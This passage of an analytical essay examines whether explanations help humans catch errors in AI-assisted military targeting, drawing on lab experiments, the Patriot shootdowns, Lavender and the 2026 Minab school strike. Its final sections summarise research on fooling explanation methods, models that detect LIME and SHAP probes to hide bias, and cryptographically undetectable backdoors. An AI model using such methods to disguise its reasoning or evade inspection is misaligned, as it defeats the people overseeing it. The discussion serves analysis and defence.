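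The participants were members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn defended this choice by arguing that relatively junior personnel would do such a task and that there was no reason to expect them to do it differently. A later experiment gives reason to doubt the second point. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

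In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and civilians in 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time if the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6 per cent if it had not, whereas civilians changed theirs about as often in both cases.

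Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, but their experiment can't establish that. The cadets took part in 2025 and the civilians in 2022, and the cadets were volunteers who earned a little course credit. The cadets were also better at the task from the start, getting 77 per cent correct in practice against the civilians' 52 per cent. The adjustment for practice scores may not remove every effect of that difference in skill.

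Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure probably overstates distrust. It seems to include trials in which the person's first answer already agreed with the advice, so they had nothing to change. Each civilian saw five easy rounds, and about four rounds in nine included AI advice, so civilians would have had roughly 1,560 easy rounds with advice in total, close to the 1,592 trials the researchers count.

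The cadets resisted most of the wrong advice without being told how the AI had reached it, because they could compare the wings and tail with a guide. This suggests that overseers don't always need to know why a system made a recommendation if they can check it themselves. Many targeting decisions have no such guide. For example, an analyst can't tell from the shape of a building whether a headquarters staff works inside.

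The University of Melbourne's *Explaining AI decisions* reports that, in research funded by Australia's defence science agency, people allocated resources better and trusted an AI planning system more when it explained its decisions. The university does not say how large the improvement was or whether the participants were soldiers. It also does not say how people performed when the planner was wrong, so the improvement might have come from following good advice more often.

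Experiments with lay participants can show how people respond to explanations in general, but their error rates probably don't apply to trained officers. Officers know more about their work and have much stronger reasons to get it right than participants offered a 50-cent bonus. But the AI in these experiments is wrong in roughly a sixth to a half of cases, and a good targeting system might be wrong far less often. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more over-reliance errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An analyst who has just seen 200 sound recommendations may check the next one less closely than a crowd worker who has just seen the AI fail.

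### What happens when time is short

Most of these experiments set no time limit. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop and colleagues compared people who saw the AI's advice at once with people who first had to decide without it. Under time pressure, those who saw the advice at once were significantly faster and, in some comparisons, just as accurate.

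Deciding first therefore has a drawback, and it may also protect people less when they are hurried. Over-reliance among those who decided first rose slightly under time pressure, although this probably depended on how the experiment divided the time between the first and second decisions. Horowitz and Kahn similarly found that people were about three percentage points more likely to change their answer in the harder rounds. Those rounds differed in both the time allowed and how much of the aircraft was visible, so the effect of time alone is unclear.

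Some safeguards simply don't fit the time available. The 30-second wait in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment is longer than the twenty seconds that Israeli analysts reportedly spent on each Lavender recommendation. (Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such short reviews were probably wrong.)

Less time also changes which explanations are worth showing. In twenty seconds, an analyst can read "main source: database entry, nine years old" and hold the recommendation for someone else to examine, but can't assess a heatmap, a list of fifteen weighted factors and a written summary. A designer who adds all three to meet a transparency requirement may make the analyst less likely to notice the entry's age.

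### Wood's case against relying on explanations

Wood goes further than these findings, taking the view that explanations help designers more than users. An engineer who learns that a model relies on perimeter walls can change its training, which an officer in the middle of an operation can't do. Explanations can also speed up the search for a fault after a system behaves unexpectedly.

Wood separately considers unsupervised weapons. Nobody is there to read an explanation while such a weapon is in use. Its makers could try to explain its behaviour beforehand, but they can't foresee every angle, temperature and type of lighting it will encounter. Nor could they list the factors that might affect it without either making the list too long to use or leaving out some that matter.

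Even when a person supervises the system, a short explanation can omit the detail that misled the model, while a full one may overwhelm someone who has seconds to act or require a computer scientist's training to understand. Some opaque systems may not need explanations. Wood's example is AI pilots for close combat between fighter aircraft, where mistaken targets are much less likely.

Wood argues that a supervisor needs to be able to predict the system, and that this ability comes from training with that particular system. Wood compares the supervisor to a soldier who handles a combat dog. The handler can't see into the dog's mind but knows when it is likely to misbehave. An animal psychologist might explain dogs in general much better and still predict this one worse. Wood makes the same point with a family pet, Buddy, who sniffs in at least six different ways. Wood can tell them apart,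 but a stranger who reads that one kind is "faster" wouldn't know what it is faster than.

Wood also warns that explanations can create false confidence. Commanders may assume that someone who has trained on one explainable system can safely operate another. They may let people with little training use a system because it provides explanations. An organisation may also treat explainability as a formality to complete before deployment, then neglect the training that would have made the system safe.

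The experiments support part of this argument. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made wrong advice more persuasive on two of three tasks. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people given explanations were far worse at finding the AI's errors than people working alone. Horowitz and Kahn's results also fit Wood's concern about superficial training, since people with a moderate background in AI were the most willing to follow the AI. But these experiments tested individuals, so they don't show whether armies with explainable systems spend less on training.

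The evidence for training with a particular system is thinner. Bansal and colleagues' book reviewers seem to have learned from repeated feedback when to ignore the AI. The West Point cadets had never worked with their adviser before, so familiarity with it can't explain why they resisted its mistakes. Their general education or their skill at recognising aircraft is a likelier reason. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, share Wood's emphasis and propose laboratories where a military team and its own AI system would learn together, but they do not test this arrangement.

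The comparison with dogs also has limits. A handler usually finds out quickly whether the dog was right, but an analyst may never learn whether a destroyed building was a headquarters. Without that feedback, years of working with a system may increase an analyst's confidence in it without improving their knowledge of it. A supplier can also retrain the model overnight, after which the analyst's experience may no longer apply. Wood's kind of training would have to include exercises with known answers, repeated after each significant update.

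The best reply to Wood is that users familiar with a system know how it tends to fail, but can't tell from that alone whether it has failed this time. An experienced analyst may know that the model often mistakes walled schools for barracks. But to judge a particular walled building, the analyst needs to know whether the model based its score on the wall or on something more reliable, such as a recent intercepted message. Vasconcelos and colleagues showed that information about a single case can greatly reduce over-reliance if it helps the user see the error quickly.

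The age of a database entry is partly evidence about the building and partly an explanation of the model, though Wood might answer that it is only evidence. The file may contain fifty items, and an analyst who learns from an explanation that the score depends mainly on this entry knows which one to check. The date then gives the analyst a reason to doubt it. Wood's objections are convincing against heatmaps and long justifications, but much weaker against a short explanation that points to something the user can verify. Wood also accepts that explanations might help people who already work well with a system.

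An armed force could test whether explanations help its own analysts catch errors. It could plant known errors in a training exercise and give all the analysts the same preparation and time limit. Half would see only the score, and half would also see the main source and its date. The force could then count how many planted errors each half caught and how many sound recommendations each half rejected.

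## Would explanations have prevented the targeting errors that have happened?

Nobody can measure how many real targeting errors explanations would have prevented, because no armed force has run a wartime experiment comparing crews with and without them. But investigators and journalists have described several errors in enough detail to compare what people saw on their screens with what they needed to know.

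### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed its pilot.

The battery's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the battery's crew saw a missile symbol apparently heading for their own radar. The aircraft had not answered the electronic query that identifies friendly aircraft, and the crew had about a minute to decide. The British inquiry found the software's criteria too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of the threat from Iraq. The battery's full communications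 equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery had no good link to the wider air-defence network.

Engineers had written Patriot's classification rules by hand, so anyone with access to the code could have explained why it labelled the Tornado a missile. A faithful explanation on the crew's screen might have listed the track's speed, its descent and the lack of a transponder reply. An experienced operator might have realised that a friendly jet coming in to land with a faulty transponder would look the same. But a less experienced one could easily have taken the three reasons as confirmation that the track was a missile, as people in laboratory studies often did when wrong advice came with an explanation.

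The crew had a greater need for information about the sky around them. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in a period when Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken one in 10,000 of those sorties for a missile, it would have shown about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and almost a third of the apparent missiles on the screen would have been friendly aircraft.

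John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied the shootdowns for the Army and wrote about them again in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He blames the way the Army divided the work between software and people. Its engineers had automated most of the process and left crews to monitor a system that was usually right. People do this badly for long periods. Crews practised fixed drills and learned to trust the software, although earlier tests had shown that it sometimes misclassified aircraft. Two of Patriot's eleven engagements in the war hit friendly aircraft.

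Hawley proposed training crews to a much higher level and giving them a real part in decisions. An explanation would probably have been most useful to a reviewer before the war. A reviewer who read the criteria for anti-radiation missiles and asked which friendly aircraft might also meet them could have found the fault months in advance.

### Lavender and the twenty-second check

In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an account of Lavender based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. The officers described software that scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and that at one point marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. After staff checked a sample of several hundred and found about nine in ten correct, the army allowed officers to act on the list without examining why the software had chosen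 someone or looking at the raw intelligence.

One officer described spending about twenty seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. That check could catch an error only if the software had marked a woman. If the software was wrong about one person in ten, a list of 37,000 people would contain about 3,700 mistakes, and nearly all the mistakes involving men would pass the check.

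The Israeli military denies using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Logs of these reviews would help settle the dispute, but the military has not published any.

If the officers' account is right, they had no explanation and no duty to look for one. A list of the features behind a score might have exposed some of the errors they described. The software reportedly confused militants with relatives, with police and civil defence workers who had similar patterns of communication, and with people using a militant's old phone. In the last case, "High score: phone linked to a known operative" would be a faithful explanation, but it would make the phone's new user look like a militant. The officer would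 also need to know when someone last confirmed who was carrying the phone.

Even that would have made little difference without a change in the rules. The army had reportedly measured the error rate and accepted it. Making 37,000 checks takes about 206 hours at twenty seconds each and about 3,080 hours at five minutes each. To give officers time to use explanations, the army would have had to provide the extra hours or shorten the list.

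### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had hit the school with two cruise missiles, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

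Most of the dead were children, but counts differ. The UN mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm, individually identified 157 dead, including 123 children, and puts the total between 157 and 168, according to the Associated Press (AP) investigation *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, published by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Iranian state media gave a figure of 168. The AP treats this as the total, but Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, treats it as the number of children and adds 14 adults, for a total of 182. Iranian authorities also gave a figure of at least 175, which a group of senators repeated in a July letter released by Senator Schiff's office (2026). The count of 157 is the best supported because researchers matched it to named people,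 but it may be incomplete.

The US government has published no findings of its own. An officer from outside Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, led an inquiry and delivered a report to the command in April, but the Pentagon had not released it by late October. Bloomberg's sources said senior officials planned to wait until after the November midterm elections. Admiral Brad Cooper, the command's head, came closest to an official admission when he testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). President Trump said he did not think the United States was responsible, and later said that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible.

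Nearly everything known about how the error happened therefore comes from unnamed officials speaking to journalists.

### How the school stayed on the target list

The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images found that a wall went up between the school and the base at some point from 2013 to 2016 (reported in Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). A similar analysis by the *Washington Post*, also published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), found separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area visible on Google Earth as early as 2017.

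The American target database did not record the change. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains this database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a *Los Angeles Times* report. One *Post* source thought either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff was responsible for updating the school's record.

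A former DIA analyst said in a Sky documentary that internal rules required staff to revalidate fully developed targets every three to five years, but that targets often went much longer without revalidation (relayed in Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026, *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*). The analyst also said that staff had developed only a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran, and that the agency's leaders knew about the backlog and accepted it.

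In 2019, an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the target database, so the note never reached the commanders. An American official similarly told the AP that one analyst had identified the building as a school about seven years earlier, but that the people who developed targets did not know.

Before the war, officers used records like this one to prepare target lists. CNN's sources said the target-development software displayed alerts that intelligence was old and needed rechecking, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Senior commanders bypassed the alerts and approved the targets. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", because they were in a hurry to supply targets for the start of the war.

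The records also went into Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources. Bloomberg reported in September that Maven had included the school among its recommended sites for the first day. Bloomberg's sources, who had been involved in the military's internal review, said that some Central Command staff had placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), citing the *New York Times*, Central Command officers then created the coordinates for the strike from the outdated DIA data.

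The remaining checks either used the same data or may not have taken place. Orenstein (2026) points out in *When Intelligence Fails* that a military lawyer who relied on the DIA's classification would not have found the mistake. American doctrine makes vetting the underlying intelligence optional, and the *Los Angeles Times* could not establish whether anyone had ordered it. Bloomberg's sources said that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the teams that do this work by 90 per cent, according to Michigan Public (2026). A former member told the AP that staff already knew the military's list of protected sites, such as schools and hospitals, was out of date, but that the cuts had stopped work on updating it.

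### Was it a human error or an AI error?

In March, Albergotti (2026) reported in Semafor, in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that the fault lay with the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. The sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, said that the base was a deliberate target, meaning one that staff choose in advance, and that AI mostly helped to find unknown or moving targets. Reviewers would have looked at the list again in the last day or two before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they could have asked for computer-vision software to compare old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

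Albergotti argued that AI would have been less likely to make this mistake, because it could have used public information that the analysts missed. Even a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school, according to Reuters. Other early reports also played down the role of language models. *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, from heise online, said a chatbot such as Claude had apparently not been decisive in selecting the target.

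Bloomberg's September investigation put more of the blame on how officers used AI. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises the failures Bloomberg described: old intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems.

The two accounts agree that the false information came from a record people had failed to correct years before Maven used it, but they disagree about whether AI made the error harder to catch. Semafor's sources described how the military usually works, three weeks after the strike, while Bloomberg's had been involved in the internal review and spoke six months later. Bloomberg's account therefore deserves more weight here, although its sources are also anonymous. It still does not show that officers would have checked the building if a human analyst had recommended it. A former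 senior defence official told the *Post* that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a target list.

Orenstein suggested in March that AI may have given an old error "a false aura of analytical confidence". Maven's logs might show whether that happened, but few people have access to the evidence. Cohen's sources said that Central Command had restricted the interviews with service members to a handful of officers. They also said that, as of early July, nobody had ordered the in-depth review that the DIA usually does after a notable strike. An American official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace that review.

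### What an explanation of Maven would have shown

Nobody outside the military has seen what Maven displayed about the school. Suppose it gave a perfectly faithful explanation of its recommendation. It might have listed the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility within 100 yards of an active naval base, and listed such facilities as a priority for the first day. The explanation would have described the model's reasons correctly while repeating the false entry that classified the school as a Guard facility.

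A Shapley value or a circuit diagram would not have exposed the error either, because the model had not malfunctioned. The record it was given described the site as an enemy naval facility, so recommending the site as a target was reasonable.

A counterfactual explanation might have done slightly better, by showing the officer that the database classification was the item to check. The officer would then have needed to know where the classification came from and how old it was.

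The most useful date to show would have been the last time someone confirmed what the building was for, which was probably before the wall went up. The *New York Times* reported that the imagery used was seven years old, according to The Decoder. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the wall, the entrances and the play area were already there, and a label that said "imagery: 2019" would have made the classification look newer than it was. The Decoder also says that staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database, so a label with the date of the last review might have made the classification look even newer.

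Senator Tim Kaine's letter to Hegseth (Office of Senator Kaine, 2026) refers to the school's inclusion on "lists of verified targets". A label such as "verified" does not give the reader a date, a source or a name.

Provenance would have given an officer a reason to check the building, and a map search or a recent satellite image could then have shown that it was a school. The 2019 note would have been more useful because it recorded that the site had changed. Getting the note onto the screen required connecting two databases, which could be done without understanding how Maven ranks targets.

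### Why the reported warnings were not enough

CNN's sources say the software showed commanders that much of the intelligence was old, and that the commanders went ahead with the strike anyway. If so, displaying the age of the data was not enough to prevent it.

The reported alerts seem to have been general. Common Dreams reported that senior officials received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". If most of the database was out of date, most of the targets would have carried the same warning, and officials could not have used it to tell which targets were wrong.

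Suppose a list has 1,000 targets, ten of which are wrong. An alert for old data flags all ten, but also 80 per cent of the 990 correct ones, so only about 1 per cent of the 802 flagged targets are wrong. Now suppose that software compares each target's record with public maps and recent images, and flags nine of the ten wrong targets and 5 per cent of the correct ones. It flags about 59 targets, of which 15 per cent are wrong. If each flag takes an hour to investigate, ten reviewers need about 80 hours for the first set and six for the second.

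A commander would be tempted to dismiss all the alerts in the first set, but would find it much harder to justify dismissing all those in the second. These error rates are invented, and the second check would still miss one of the ten, but a specific warning is more useful than a general one.

Commanders could also bypass the alerts and keep the targets on the list. Software could instead remove a target automatically when its record passes a certain age, and restore it only after a named person has confirmed what the building is used for. The command would have had fewer targets to strike on the first day. But this building was not going to move, so officers could have postponed the strike if they could not confirm its use in time. The duty to take feasible precautions seems to favour that choice.

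The difference between general and specific warnings may also affect who is responsible. Orenstein argued in March that commanders were unlikely to be criminally liable for the failure under international rules on command responsibility unless someone had specifically warned them of the misclassification. The warnings reported in July were that the intelligence was old. No reporting so far shows that the commanders who approved the strike knew the building was a school.

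### Fourteen minutes for each target

Maven, with Claude embedded in it, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so 1,000 recommendations in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Ten reviewers working in parallel, without breaks, would have about 14 minutes for each one:

$$\frac{10 \times 86{,}400 \text{ s}}{1{,}000} = 864 \text{ s} \approx 14 \text{ minutes}$$

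Fourteen minutes is long enough to notice the age of a record, search a public map and compare two satellite images. It may not be long enough to get an answer from another agency or to order a new image. The *Post* reported that a three-star commander usually approves strikes, and adding reviewers does not give that commander more time. One commander approving all 1,000 in a day would have 86 seconds for each if working all 24 hours, or 43 seconds in a twelve-hour working day.

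These are averages, so they don't show how long anyone spent on the school. The strike came about an hour after the bombing began, so the school was almost certainly already on a target list. The United States had spent decades planning for a possible war with Iran, and planners added hundreds more sites in the last weeks before the war. That rush may explain why nobody caught the error then, but the wall had been visible for about ten years.

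The pace may also increase. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that American forces struck about 5,000 targets in 96 hours, or one every 69 seconds, and that the Pentagon hopes to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. At 1,000 an hour, ten reviewers would have 36 seconds for each target, and restoring the 14 minutes would require 240 reviewers.

Witnesses raised this problem with Congress on 16 September, arguing that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The calculations support their argument, at least for a single commander.

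### Changes since the strike

Central Command has since added more AI and tightened its procedures for reviewing planned targets before it authorises strikes. Bloomberg reported that the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Analysts also have more public information about civilian activity near targets.

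These changes address the failure at Minab more directly than an explanation of Maven's ranking would. A public map doesn't depend on the DIA's database, so it can reveal errors that a lawyer reading the DIA's own classification could not find. Software can also check every record on a list, including those no analyst has time to open.

The new checks will make mistakes too. In Pentagon data from 2024, cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. Maven has probably improved since then, and comparing a record with a map is a different task from recognising a vehicle. But officers who know that software has checked a target may look less closely themselves, so a school that the software missed could be harder to catch than before.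 Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's original Maven project, warned Semafor about the risk of "short-circuiting critical human review".

Maven also can't correct the main database. If it flags a school that the DIA lists as a naval facility, the entry stays wrong until a person changes it, and other systems that read the database still receive the old classification. It is unclear from the published accounts whether a flag now stops a strike or whether a commander can still bypass it.

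## Can an adversary corrupt the system and its explanation together?

American staff failed to update the database entry for the Minab school, and as far as the public record shows, nobody falsified it. But in war, adversaries also try to make each other's software make errors, and someone who can manipulate a model's output may be able to manipulate its explanation too. The officer would then be checking a false output against a false explanation.

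What an adversary can do depends on what they can touch.

| Adversary | What they can touch | Whom they want to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy forces | The scene that the sensors record | The operator |
| A dishonest supplier, or an intruder | The data, the model or the explanation software | The operator and the national reviewer |
| The system's owner | Everything, including what visitors see | Courts, the public and foreign inspectors |

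### Decoys and altered images

Enemy forces can fool a targeting model without knowing anything about machine learning. In 1944, the Allies set out dummy landing craft in south-east England to make Germany expect a landing near Calais. Today an army might park three plywood trucks in the courtyard of a walled building. If the model mistakes them for real trucks, the building's score as a target goes up, and a perfectly faithful explanation will list the three trucks as the reason. The army could also put swings and a climbing frame in the yard of its headquarters to lower the score.

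An explanation can still help against decoys if it shows that a score depends on something easy to fake. An analyst who sees that the trucks account for most of the 0.9 score can check whether a heat sensor picks up warm engines, or whether the trucks have moved since last week. The enemy would then have to fake the heat and the movement as well. But an enemy who captures a screen showing these explanations learns which cues to fake.

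Someone who can alter the image file can make changes too faint for a person to notice. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) used such changes to alter the explanation while keeping the label the same. An algorithm slightly adjusted the pixels of photographs from two standard collections to push the heatmap as far as possible from the original. For all three explanation methods tested (plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT), this produced pictures that looked the same to a person and got the same label from the network but had very different heatmaps.

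This can happen because many heatmaps show slopes, and a surface can be steep in places without rising or falling much overall. Suppose the score varies with the brightness *x* of one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, like this:

$$S(x) = 0.9 + 0.01\,\sin(500x)$$

The score stays between 0.89 and 0.91. But its slope is 5 cos(500*x*), which can swing from +5 to −5 when *x* changes by about 0.006. That is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image, yet a heatmap based on the gradient would change completely. Real networks are less regular, but Ghorbani and colleagues traced the same problem in them to this kind of curvature.

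Enemy forces on the ground probably can't exploit this, because haze, camera angle and file compression would swamp such fine adjustments. An intruder on the link between the satellite and the analyst might be able to. The analyst can get some protection by redrawing the heatmap for several copies of the image, each with a little random noise added, and ignoring it if the highlights shift widely between copies.

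### Heatmaps fitted to mislead

A supplier doesn't have to tamper with each image, because it can train the model to produce misleading heatmaps for all of them. Heo and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, took image networks that others had already trained and trained them a little further with a second goal:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} + \lambda \times \text{distance from the desired heatmap}$$

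Training minimizes the loss, and *λ* sets how much the heatmap counts. In some runs, the desired heatmap highlighted an irrelevant part of the picture, such as its edge. In others, the researchers swapped the heatmaps for two classes, so that the map for one object highlighted the other. The networks lost little accuracy. The false heatmaps also appeared on pictures outside the training set, and a network trained to fool one heatmap method often fooled others.

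Heo and colleagues tested whether they had changed the networks' actual reasoning, in which case the new heatmaps might be accurate. They removed parts of each picture in order of supposed importance, watched the output, and concluded that the networks still relied on much the same parts as before.

This could explain the highlighted trucks in the earlier example. Suppose a supplier knows that its model relies on perimeter walls and that a reviewer would reject it for that. The supplier could train the model so that its heatmaps highlight vehicles instead. The random-weights test that Adebayo and colleagues devised would probably not reveal the fraud, because these heatmaps depend on the trained weights. Erasing the wall and running the model again would reveal it, since the score would still fall from 0.9 to 0.3.

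### Models that detect a probe

LIME and SHAP also run the model on altered inputs, but a dishonest owner can anticipate what those inputs will look like. LIME covers parts of a satellite image with grey patches, which real images don't have, and SHAP may create records that combine a barracks with a primary school's traffic, which few real records do. The owner can therefore build a system that detects such inputs and treats them differently. Volkswagen cheated American emissions tests similarly, with engine software that detected the test and cut emissions during it.

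Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers of this kind from three parts:

1. A biased rule decides real cases. For the data on COMPAS, the courts' rearrest tool, this rule used only the defendant's race.
2. A harmless rule decides artificial cases, using a feature that has nothing to do with race.
3. A detector, trained on real records and altered copies of them, chooses which rule to apply.

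The system discriminated by race in the real cases, but LIME ranked the harmless feature first. SHAP was harder to fool and more often ranked race among the top features, though usually not first. *SHLIME* (2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment and tested several combinations of LIME and SHAP, some of which exposed the hidden bias much better than either method alone. An owner who knew which combination a reviewer planned to use could presumably train the detector on that one too.

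A government could promise not to use ethnicity when its software scores people as suspected militants, then break the promise and still show visitors a list of respectable factors for every score. A reviewer with access to the government's records could get around the detector, which recognises only altered records, by comparing unaltered records of people who are alike in most respects but differ in ethnicity. This works only if the records are genuine and the model being reviewed is the same one the government uses in the field.

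### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

A careful reviewer could expose all of these tricks by running the model on the right inputs. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a supplier can hide some kinds of backdoor from any practical test. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger.

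"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well on the bank's test cases, but the company can get any application approved by slightly changing the requested amount. A supplier of targeting software might similarly be able to get a headquarters classified as harmless by slightly changing the input data.

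In the formal version, honest training produces a classifier *h*. A dishonest supplier produces a different classifier *h̃* and a secret key. With the key, the supplier can change any input *x* into a very similar input *x′* that gets the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test *T* that a computer can finish in a feasible time,

$$\bigl|\Pr[T(h)=1] - \Pr[T(\tilde h)=1]\bigr| \text{ is negligible}$$

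Here *T* = 1 means that the test reports a backdoor. The test may flag some models that have a backdoor, but it will flag models without one just as often.

Whether a backdoor counts as undetectable depends on what the inspector can see. If the inspector can only run the model, the backdoor is undetectable when no feasible test can find a difference between the model's answers and those of a clean version. If the inspector also has the weights, the weights of the two models must be indistinguishable too. Goldwasser and colleagues give a construction for each case.

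The construction that hides a backdoor from someone who can only run the model uses digital signatures, which let one person sign a message with a secret key and anyone else check the signature with a public one. The supplier adds a signature checker to the model. The checker treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and changes the model's output if the signature is valid. Testers will practically never produce a valid signature by accident. If the chance were one in 2¹²⁸ per input, a billion tests a second for a century would have about one chance in 10²⁰ of producing one. But someone who examines the weights may notice the checker.

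The other construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. It works for networks with one hidden layer, where the supplier draws that layer's weights at random and trains only the final layer. The supplier runs the correct training program on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers, which look normal but contain a faint repeating pattern in one secret direction. Adding the key to an input flips the sign of every hidden feature, which reverses the answer.

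| | Signature construction | Random-number construction |
|---|---|---|
| Works on | Any classifier | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer |
| Assumes | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, infeasible to reverse) | Certain lattice problems, or a statistical problem called sparse PCA, are hard to solve |
| Hidden if the inspector can only run the model | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden if the inspector has the weights | No guarantee | Yes |
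| Someone who sees a triggered input can make new ones | No | Yes, given the original input too |

Most cryptographers believe these assumptions, and some of the newest encryption standards depend on similar lattice problems. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether one backdoor could have the advantages of both constructions.

### Why inspecting the finished model is not enough

The theorem also implies that, on ordinary images, the explanations of a backdoored network must look just like those of an honest one. Heatmaps, LIME, SHAP and the methods for tracing a network's circuits are all procedures that a computer runs on a model. If one of them gave recognisably different results on ordinary images for the two kinds of network, an inspector could use it to tell them apart, and the theorem rules out any feasible test that does this.

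Certificates of robustness have the same problem. Suppose a training method guaranteed that no small change to an input could alter a model's answer. A supplier with an undetectable backdoor for that method could deliver a model whose answer to any input can be reversed by slightly changing that input, and no feasible test could distinguish it from the robust model.

Further training may not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to add one layer to any network that leaves its answers the same but stops ordinary training steps from changing the network. A buyer who tried to remove a signature backdoor with a little more training would fail, though they might notice, if they checked, that the weights had not changed.

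Investigators would be in a better position after an attack. If a log kept the exact inputs, they could rerun the model on the input that triggered the backdoor. With the random-number construction, they could find the key by subtracting the original input from the altered one. But they may not have the original, or any reason to suspect that particular image.

### Replies to the theorem

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training instead of the finished model. A supplier could provide a mathematical proof that it ran the agreed program on the agreed data. That isn't enough, because their second construction passes this check. The buyer must also supply the random numbers used in training, get proof that the supplier chose them fairly, or take them from several servers that are not all dishonest. Producing such a proof takes much more computing than the training does. The method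 also works only if the buyer already knows which program to run, and armed forces often hire a supplier because they lack that knowledge.

Another defense is to disable the backdoor without finding it. The user can run the model on many copies of an input, each with different random noise added, and average the answers. If the noise is much larger than the change that triggers the backdoor, the trigger no longer works. But a supplier who knows how much noise to expect can design a larger trigger, and enough noise to mask that trigger may also hide a camouflaged vehicle.

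In 2025, Goldwasser and a partly different team developed this idea in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. In the simplest case, the correct answer *f* is a linear function of the input, so for any *r*,

$$f(x) = f(x + r) - f(r)$$

The user picks a random *r*, runs the model on *x* + *r* and on *r*, and subtracts. Each input looks random by itself, so a trigger hidden in *x* is very unlikely to work. The user needs no access to the weights, but the method works only if the correct answers have a simple mathematical structure, and nobody knows of one that links the pixels of an image to the presence of a headquarters.

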